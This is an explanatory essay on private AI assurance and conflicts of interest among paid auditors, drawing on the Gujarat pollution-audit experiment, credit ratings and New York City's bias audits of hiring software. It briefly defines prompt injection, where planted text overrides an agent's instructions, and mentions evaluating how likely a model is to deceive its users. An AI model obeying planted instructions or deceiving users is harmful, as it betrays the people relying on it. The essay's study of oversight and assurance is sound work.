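# Private AI assurance alongside regulation, and conflicts of interest in setting its standards

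## What AI assurance is, who pays for it and why it is proposed

AI assurance means assessing an AI system, or its developer's practices, and telling other people how far they can trust it. Security auditors, nonprofit research groups and insurance companies now provide it. Supporters say it can protect people while legislatures are still deliberating. Critics doubt that the checks find much, and object that some of the firms selling them also help write the standards the checks use.

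Suppose a bank wants software agents to process its invoices and is considering UiPath, an automation company. UiPath (2025) announced in October 2025 that Schellman, a certification firm, had certified the company to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard is published by ISO and the IEC, two bodies that draw on national standards organisations around the world. UiPath's salespeople can show the bank the certificate. The vendor ordinarily chooses the certifier and pays the bill, an arrangement called the client-pays model. The bank relies on the result, although it had no say in the check and paid nothing for it.

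The bank learns only about UiPath's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which the company runs its AI work, because that is what Schellman examined. The security executive Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers this system and not the behaviour of the agents. A well-run company can still sell an agent that pays the wrong invoice. UiPath (2026) later announced a certificate for the agents themselves, which Schellman had audited against AIUC-1, a standard from a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, lists UiPath as a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, so UiPath helped to shape the requirements its agents were audited against.

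### What each kind of check lets a buyer conclude

The services offered to the bank have similar names. In *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, Bogen (2025) complains that people often use these terms interchangeably. Some of the products the bank could buy are safety tools, which reduce harm directly but don't assess the AI system. For example, content filters block certain outputs, parental controls limit what a child can do, and age checks keep children out. Buying a filter doesn't tell the buyer how well it works.

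Someone has to run an evaluation, a technical test of what a system can do or how it behaves, to find out whether the filter works. The bank then learns how well a particular version did on particular tasks. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stress that testing only produces information. At this stage, nobody has vouched that the product meets a requirement.

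An audit is a systematic check against stated criteria or claims. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, the criteria are set first so that the auditor knows what evidence to collect. The bank can then conclude how far the company or the system met those criteria in the areas the auditor examined.

Certification adds a formal statement by a third party that a product or organisation meets a standard. When a vendor makes the same statement about itself or its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps think a declaration can be enough where a product failure would do little harm, or where the law can punish the seller or remove the product from the market.

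Attestation is the most ambiguous of these terms. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary it covers any statement that somebody has met a requirement, including certification. Accountants use it more narrowly, for a professional's signed opinion on another organisation's claims. The familiar example in the software industry is the SOC 2 report on a service company's controls. From a SOC 2 report, the bank learns that a professional examined the vendor's general controls and signed an opinion on them. It learns nothing about risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page overrides the agent's instructions. ISO/IEC also states that none of these statements is a legal guarantee by itself, so a bank that wants one has to put it in the contract.

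Accreditation is an authority's confirmation that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. Schellman, for example, describes itself as the first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 to be accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation board. The bank can conclude from this that Schellman knows how to do such work, but not that it did this particular job well. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, though some also submit to assessment by their peers.

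Assurance is the umbrella term for all of this except the tooling. Writers disagree about how much of it an audit covers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from business accounting. They say an audit examines outcomes, usually after deployment, and looks for failures to comply, while assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout the system's life, and tries to help the developers improve it. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool in a large firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, interviewed six experts, and call the resulting evidence early. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) emphasizes that an audit calls for independence, and describes a product team's review of its own system as an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. Both views have merit. The close,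 constructive relationship that Kim and colleagues want may get more faults fixed, but assessors also find it hardest to deliver bad news in that kind of relationship.

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from a British government advisory body, distinguished compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. Certification is a form of compliance assurance, so a certifier can follow every step correctly and still miss a harm that nobody thought of when drafting the standard.

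### First, second and third parties

In a first-party check, a provider examines its own product. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the check is still first-party if a consultant does the work under the provider's control. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank testing an AI agent before signing a contract, a consumer group, or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party check is done by someone who did not build or buy the system and does not sell it.

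Bogen uses the same labels differently, defining a second party as a reviewer that has a contract with the company under review. That would include many commercial certifiers, so the same firm can be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition and a second party under the CDT's. The definitions differ because ISO/IEC's doesn't consider who pays the assessor. It requires only that the assessor be free of the provider's control and have no interest in the product as a user.

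Because the boundaries between the labels are so unclear, Bogen instead classifies checks as having low, moderate or high independence. The level depends on who decides which systems the assessor sees and what it may ask, who controls publication, and whether the assessor hopes for more work from the same client or similar ones.

In-house reviewers have low independence. They know the system and can talk to the people who built it, but they may need permission to pursue a question or share an answer, and companies often fail to act on the bad news they receive. Outsiders under contract have moderate independence, which depends heavily on the contract's terms. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired an audit firm called ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the results. The report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Academics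 who audited a rival, pymetrics, published their contract and budget. The company paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and it could not edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised them for a conflict of interest.

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups who work without the company's consent are the most independent and can publish what they like. But they often see only what any customer sees, so they may miss or misread a fault. More access tends to mean less independence, and most commercial assurance providers give up some independence to get access.

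### The case for private assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed argument for private checks. It covers "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, but much of the reasoning also applies to the bank's invoice agent. Much of what an outsider would need to know is confidential, often for good reason, and takes an expert to interpret, so publishing more documents will not be enough. A company racing to release a product is also badly placed to judge whether it is safe enough, so someone else has to check. These reasons alone do not explain why the state shouldn't do the checking.

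One argument for private AI assurance is that a private body can rewrite its tests without waiting for a legislature to vote. AI systems change so often that an audit finding can become outdated within days or weeks. Legislatures move more slowly, and in other industries they have often acted only after a disaster. The United States, for example, made approval of drugs before sale mandatory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

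Expertise is another reason to use private auditors. Governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, whereas an auditor who works for several developers can compare them and pass good safeguards from one to another. But government teams are not always smaller. By Brundage and colleagues' own rough count, the nonprofit evaluator METR employed 21 to 50 people at the end of 2025, and Apollo Research, another nonprofit, employed 15 to 20. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

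Private checks can also work across borders more easily than statutes. Carnahan and Phelps describe how accreditors and certifiers assess one another so that each can accept the other's results, which may spare a manufacturer from repeating tests in a second country. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to accept foreign results that offer equivalent assurance. Cross-border assurance of frontier AI is still mostly unrealized. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, and they point to data-transfer laws and export controls that could keep foreign auditors out.

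Even if no law required AI assurance, buyers and insurers could still demand it. A bank without its own AI specialists can rely on a shared audit. Insurers, some of which exclude AI harms altogether, need comparable data on risk before they can price a policy. Without credible checks, a careful developer pays for its precautions while a careless one makes the same claims and spends less. If buyers and insurers insist on seeing an audit, the advantage shifts to the careful developer. Brundage and colleagues also give a political reason for using private auditors, which is that no single institution then holds all the power over AI.

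The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which carry out AI assurance or have a business interest in it, although the paper states that authorship implies no endorsement by an employer. These affiliations do not refute the paper's case, but they are an example of the conflict of interest at issue. The paper includes an appendix on the dangers of having clients pay for assurance.

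### The case against

When assessors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, they can end up rubber-stamping those companies' systems, and the bias need not be conscious. Bogen observes that an auditor with full control over its report may still soften a finding because it wants the next contract, from this company or another in the same industry. In frontier AI, an evaluator may be more concerned about access than money, since a developer it embarrasses may not let it test the next model. Insurers or regulators could pay for assessments instead, or an industry-wide levy could fund them. Brundage and colleagues find payment by insurers or regulators the most promising, but they don't yet recommend a particular model because so few studies have tested the alternatives.

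Narrow scope is a separate problem that can arise even when the auditor is honest. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, which is of little use to someone who wants to know that the pot is electrically safe. An AI agent has many such parts, including the model, the tools it can call and the data it can reach, and the vendor may decide which of them the auditor sees. Zeltser warns that if the certificate is vague about which agent, model version and data flows the audit covered, it usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

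Even when an audit has the right scope, its measurements can be poor. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers considerably, and a high score may reflect memorization if test questions leaked into the training data. Thresholds for passing can be arbitrary. Bogen reports that a fair-lending monitor at the lending company Upstart tried to establish whether another model would be equally accurate and less discriminatory. The monitor and the company deadlocked over the method, chiefly over how to treat statistical uncertainty, even though they had access, expertise and a precise question. Some harms are even harder to measure because, as Diakopoulos notes, they become visible only over a long period, and audits are poorly suited to detecting them.

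Finally, the people who know enough to write the criteria often have something to sell. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows a certifier or a trade association to own the scheme it works under, as a government might. A vendor helping to write the criteria has reason to favour requirements that its product already meets, and a testing firm has reason to favour requirements that call for more tests. But if they are excluded, the rules may well miss how agents fail, because the people writing them will never have built one. In 2021 CDEI named the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance, and such a gap gives an advantage to whoever produces the first draft.

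### Three questions, and two meanings of "alongside"

Whether private assurance works is partly a matter of fact, and it helps to split the matter into three questions.

Whether protection arrived before the law depends partly on when the checks began and when a statute took effect. But an early certificate protects people only if someone changes a product, a purchase or an insurance premium because of it. Audits produce information, as Diakopoulos puts it, and other people have to act on it.

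A long run of clean reports doesn't show whether inspections catch real faults, because either sound products or lenient inspectors could produce it. To find out which, someone with no stake in the result has to test the products again.

The evidence for who shaped the criteria is a list of who drafted them, who voted on them and who paid for the work, along with what each of them sells. A seller's presence on the list establishes a conflict of interest. Showing that the conflict did damage requires further evidence, such as a requirement that the drafters weakened to suit a product.

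A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee good answers to the others. A check could be on the market years before any statute and still miss most of the faults in the systems it covers, and a committee made up mostly of vendors could still produce a demanding standard.

Private assurance "alongside" regulation can also mean two things. Private checks could substitute for law, doing its job where no law exists, so that a legislature can rely on them instead of legislating. Or they could complement law by making it work better, in which case they may be much less effective without it. Brundage and colleagues argue only for private checks as a complement. They want private auditors to do most of the auditing while governments set minimum requirements for independence and competence and enforce consequences for negligent audits.

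Many existing private checks depend on the law in this way. US rules require makers of children's products to use independent laboratories, which gives the laboratories customers, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission backs the results with recalls and civil and criminal penalties. The law can also give reviewers access to information. Bogen recounts that when Meta settled a federal case over discriminatory housing advertisements, the agreement listed the information the company had to give an outside reviewer, and a court could resolve disputes. Proposals to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would verify AI systems against goals set by a government, would make these bodies depend on the law from the start.

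Without the law, private testers in arrangements like these would keep their skills but lose much of their leverage. The successes of these arrangements are therefore evidence that private checks work when combined with law, but only weak evidence that they could work without it. Failures call for the same caution, because a useless audit may result from a statute that requires auditors to measure the wrong thing.

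## How payment changes audits, from an experiment in India and credit ratings

In an ordinary audit market, it is hard to tell whether auditors write softer reports for clients who pay them, because nobody knows what an auditor whose income didn't depend on the client would have written. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed how some industrial plants got their auditors, kept the existing arrangements at other plants, and had a second team measure the pollution at both groups.

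### When plants chose and paid their auditors

Farmers in Gujarat sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories dumping effluent into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the experiment. The High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. A plant of the kind in the experiment hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

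The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. A firm could not audit the same plant more than three years running, each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the board could withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But the prices suggest these safeguards did little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

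The board's staff did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers complained that the programme was useless and asked the High Court to scrap it. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to start using the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old rules.

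The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the reform. The plant had to use that auditor, so it could not choose a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one. The auditor's fee came from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold payment over an unwelcome result. The researchers fixed the fee in advance at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit.

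Engineers from independent colleges then re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. The auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where one would happen. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

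In the second year, the researchers also began paying auditors for accuracy, which they measured by comparing each auditor's readings with the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of that year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass these results to the board. They could now compare the pollution auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

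### What the second measurements showed

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit. When the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same plants, only 56 percent were.

For airborne particles, the auditors reported 93 percent of plants as compliant and placed 73 percent in a narrow band just below the limit. The colleges found 59 percent of plants over the limit and only 19 percent in that band. If plants had really clustered there, either because they cleaned up just enough to pass or because the government set the limit to suit them, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who invents a reading has no reason to put it far below the limit, and a narrow pass attracts little attention.

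Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. The improvement did not come simply from better auditors signing up, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the reform than at the others. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plants that failed to file.

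About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL is a research network that employs or funds many economists running such trials. Its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, gives the reduction as 28 percent for both air and water, which is more than the article shows for air.

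The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because honest audits changed a plant's behaviour only where it had reason to fear the board's response. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

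### Which part of the reform did the work

The effect of each part of the reform cannot be separated in this experiment. Every reformed plant got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment, the fixed fee and the re-checks together, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately.

Two findings hint that checking and rewarding accuracy improved the audits. Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, and reported pollution at the reformed plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise re-check. The experiment offers no comparable evidence for random assignment or central payment alone.

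A simple formula shows why the parts may depend on each other. An auditor gains from leniency when

F > p × L

where F is the future fees that a lenient report saves, p is the chance that somebody catches and punishes the auditor, and L is the cost of the punishment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor finds a plant over the pollution limit. An honest report would cost the auditor 60,000 rupees in future fees, from this plant and from others that hear about it. If the auditor files a false report, it has a 2 percent chance of losing its certificate, which is worth 500,000 rupees in fees. The expected penalty for a false report is therefore 10,000 rupees, which is 50,000 less than the auditor would lose by reporting honestly.

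| Arrangement (invented numbers, in rupees) | Future fees saved (F) | Expected penalty (p × L) | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60,000 | 2% × 500,000 = 10,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment only | 0 | 10,000 | No, unless the plant offers a bribe above 10,000 |
| Central payment only | 60,000 | 10,000 | Yes, because the plant still chooses whom to hire |
| Doubled fee only | 120,000 | 2% × 1,000,000 = 20,000 | Yes |
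| Re-checks only | 60,000 | 10% × 500,000 = 50,000 | Yes, but only just |
| Accuracy pay only | 60,000 | 10,000 | Yes, because nobody can measure accuracy |
| Re-checks and accuracy pay | 60,000 | 50,000 + 20,000 = 70,000 | No |
| All the reforms | 0 | 100,000 + 20,000 = 120,000 | No, unless the bribe exceeds 120,000 |

The re-check rows are based on the assumptions that the engineers examine a fifth of readings and that the regulator punishes half the false reports they expose, so p is 10 percent. Accuracy pay adds a one-in-five chance of losing 100,000 rupees in bonuses.

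Doubling the fee gives a lenient auditor twice as much to lose, but it also doubles the value of the client's favour, so which is larger doesn't change. Random assignment removes the reward for pleasing the plant, but the auditor is still cheap to bribe. Some of these results depend on the numbers chosen. For example, re-checks alone would be enough if the chance of punishment under them were 15 percent. Duflo and colleagues expected re-checks alone to be weak, because a reputation for leniency stays valuable as long as plants hire their auditors.

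In the formula, a lenient report is a deliberate calculation, but in practice it often isn't. The experiment was partly designed to test the work of Bazerman and colleagues, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, changing the incentives might have had little effect. The effect in Gujarat was large, but these auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant and had less chance to grow attached than a company's long-standing accountant.

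### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but they did not start until January 2015 because the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, had to agree to any change. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed price. An order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) shows that the board still planned to assign auditors at random.

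3ie found in 2019 that the re-checks had stopped. Officials were scrutinising the audit reports instead of sending engineers to measure again. A former official explained that the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the cause was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat kept the reforms that reduce F in the formula but postponed the re-checks, which raise p.

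India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 CAG report on air pollution, found that the figures in these audit reports did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports estimated the total quantity of pollution emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. The public could not see any of the audit reports. CAG concluded that these gaps defeated the purpose of the scheme.

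This is discouraging, but it does not show that the old leniency returned. CAG did not say whether the auditors reported figures that were too low or were just careless. Its sample also included refineries and power stations, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. Without re-checks, it is hard to know whether false reports remained less common after 2015.

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme and did not adopt it. They had no existing system of outside audits to reform. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that call for random assignment of environmental auditors but leave audit fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's owner among the work that auditors may do, so it is unclear how much say owners will keep in who audits them.

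### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies have a similar payment arrangement, in a market with far more money and expertise. A company or bank that issues a bond pays an agency such as Moody's to grade how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on the grade, as do regulators in many countries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage-based securities that later collapsed. That alone doesn't prove that the fees biased them, since many people with no fee at stake also misjudged the housing market.

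Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations (securities made by pooling debts). The surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, so the agency evidently had staff who could have produced better ratings than the ones it sold. The gap between the two teams' assessments also predicted later downgrades.

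Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may well have used different methods, but that would not obviously make the gap grow with the money involved. Neither study assigned payment at random, so I consider this evidence weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it supports the same conclusion.

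Shopping for a favourable rater can inflate ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a borderline bond has a 30 percent chance of a top grade from any one agency, and that the agencies' errors are independent. An issuer that consults three agencies and publishes only the best result has a 66 percent chance of a top grade. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that the agencies would be paid up front. An agency can then keep its fee even if the issuer dislikes the rating, but the issuer still decides which agencies to consult next time.

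Defenders of issuer payment reply that reputation keeps raters honest. An agency's ratings are worth buying only while investors believe them, so the agency could lose every client if one scandal were exposed. That makes L in the formula enormous, and no single issuer's fee is worth the risk. The argument has some support even in Gujarat, where the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also accept that reputation should work better in a market with a few large firms, as in credit ratings. But they think recent American history shows that, without regulatory oversight, even very concentrated markets do not reliably sustain good reporting.

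A large penalty deters little if it is unlikely to be imposed. A bond may take years to fail, long after the rating agency has collected its fee, and the agency can then blame the economy. Gujarat's re-checks showed within weeks whether each sampled reading was accurate, but the bond market cannot test ratings that quickly.

Governments have mostly left the payment arrangement unchanged. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to rotate their auditors. Congress instead created an oversight body and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any market that had fundamentally changed what third-party auditors stood to gain from a favourable report.

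### What carries over to AI

An AI assessor that depends on its client for the next contract, or for access to the next model, faces the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat. A price below the cost of the work is a warning sign for AI assessments, as it is for security audits. Measuring again was the remedy that most directly exposed false reports in Gujarat, but it depends on features of pollution that many AI risks lack.

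Pollution has an agreed measurement. The law sets a limit for particles in milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar answers. Some AI checks can be repeated in the same way. A second assessor can run the same test questions on the same version of a model, or check whether a company switched on the security control it described. If the answers differ widely, the difference needs an explanation.

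No comparable unit exists for how likely a model is to deceive its users, or how much it would help someone build a weapon. If two evaluators disagree about such a risk, both may be honest but have tested in different ways. The lender Upstart and its monitor, for example, deadlocked over how to measure discrimination. A regulator could hardly punish either evaluator for inaccuracy, and paying for accuracy would reward agreement with whichever evaluator the regulator had chosen as the reference. Even in Gujarat, agreement on what to measure was incomplete. CAG wanted auditors to report the total quantity of pollution, but the state government replied that its limits applied to concentration.

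Re-checking also requires a second team to examine the same thing as the first. A chimney is still there ten days after an audit, but a developer may have updated its model by then. Somebody would have to preserve the audited version, along with its tools and settings, and give the second team access to it.

Random assignment and central payment remove the reward for leniency even when nobody can prove that a report was lenient, so they do not require an agreed measurement. They therefore look more promising than re-checks for the AI risks that are hardest to measure, although there is weaker evidence for their effect in isolation. They also need enough qualified assessors to choose among. The Gujarat experiment drew on dozens of audit firms doing routine work, while only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an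 auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI too. Pooled funding for AI evaluators could end direct payment by developers without random assignment, but a developer that still chose its evaluator could pick a lenient one.

Somebody also needs the authority to impose the arrangement. Gujarat's plants had to accept the auditor they were randomly assigned because a court had made audits compulsory and the board could shut plants down. An AI developer that volunteers for an evaluation can decline an assessor it dislikes, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer gives it a reason to accept.

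## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

New York City has given AI auditors customers who must buy an audit, as the High Court did for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The employer or the software's vendor still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

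### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess candidates for a job or promotion, at any stage from screening to final choice, if the job is tied to an office in the city. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply.

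The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that software meets this test when an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. If two companies buy the same scoring product, and one treats the score as its most important criterion while the other gives it the same weight as an interview, only the first needs an audit. An applicant can't tell which company is which.

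An auditor doesn't count as independent if it works for the employer or the vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the software, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its guidance doesn't disqualify an auditor that hopes to win next year's contract from the same client.

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. This law does not stop an employer from using software whose audit shows a large gap between groups, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

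### What an impact ratio measures

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

Suppose 80 people apply for a job and the software advances 37 of them.

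| Group (invented numbers) | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.70 |

The software advances 20 of the 40 men and 17 of the 40 women, so the ratio for women as a whole is 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.85. Both ratios are above 0.8, and the problem appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the law requires.

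Suppose ten more people applied without stating their race or sex. The law lets the auditor leave them out of the ratios as long as the summary says how many there were. If all ten were Black women and the software rejected them, it advanced only 7 of 30 Black women, and their ratio falls to 0.47. If it advanced all ten, the ratio rises to 1.13. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to published audits, 83 percent of which lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. They found that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it puts every unknown applicant in one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

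For software that scores people without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

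The ratio also doesn't measure validity, meaning whether high scorers do the job better. Software that picked people by coin toss would tend to score well on the ratio in a large sample. Local Law 144 doesn't require ratios for age or disability either, so an audit that met all its requirements could miss discrimination on those grounds. Plaintiffs suing Workday, a large supplier of human-resources software, claim that its tools discriminate against older and disabled applicants as well as minorities, according to The Baltimore Sun's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026).

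### The search for published audits

No public register of the audits exists, so researchers have had to search for them. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) found 14 employers' audits a month after enforcement began, as they report in *Null Compliance*. Later, in September 2023, the trade reporter Fleischer-Black found only five companies' results for *NYC AI Audit Law*, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

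For their main study, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students looked at the websites and recruitment profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask for corrections. The final count was 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a posted notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14, or about 5 percent, had posted an audit.

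These low counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit may use no hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It may also have posted an audit that the students missed, or be withholding one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Nobody can calculate the compliance rate without knowing how many employers use covered software.

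Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use it for New York jobs. That is a change in behaviour, although the study can't show whether applicants for those jobs were treated more fairly.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The researchers suspected that employers were publishing mostly favourable results, though the software may have treated groups that evenly. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. A low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, so a lawyer might advise a client to risk the city's fine rather than publish it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination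 case can cost far more.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, and an audit counts toward the 53 percent if only one of them is low. The 53 percent figure also shows that some employers publish unflattering results.

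The quality of the audits varied widely. The rules let an auditor use "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16 percent of the reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those scores didn't show how the software treats real people. The rules also let employers pool their data, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of it came from the company that posted the audit. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed anyone.

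### What auditors told researchers

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who work in the audit industry and analysed public comments on the city's draft rules. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that work, industry lobbying shaped which software the rules covered and helped limit the audits to race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age. Sellers and users of the software thus influenced who needed an audit and what auditors would look for.

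The auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but most employers lease their software from a vendor. The vendor holds the training data and controls the system's inner workings, so the employer can't give its auditor access to them.

People in the field also disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) also cites Groves and colleagues on this problem. The interviewees worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a bad actor could choose convenient data and still comply. On the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, a commenter on the rule argued that the city should regulate the auditors too.

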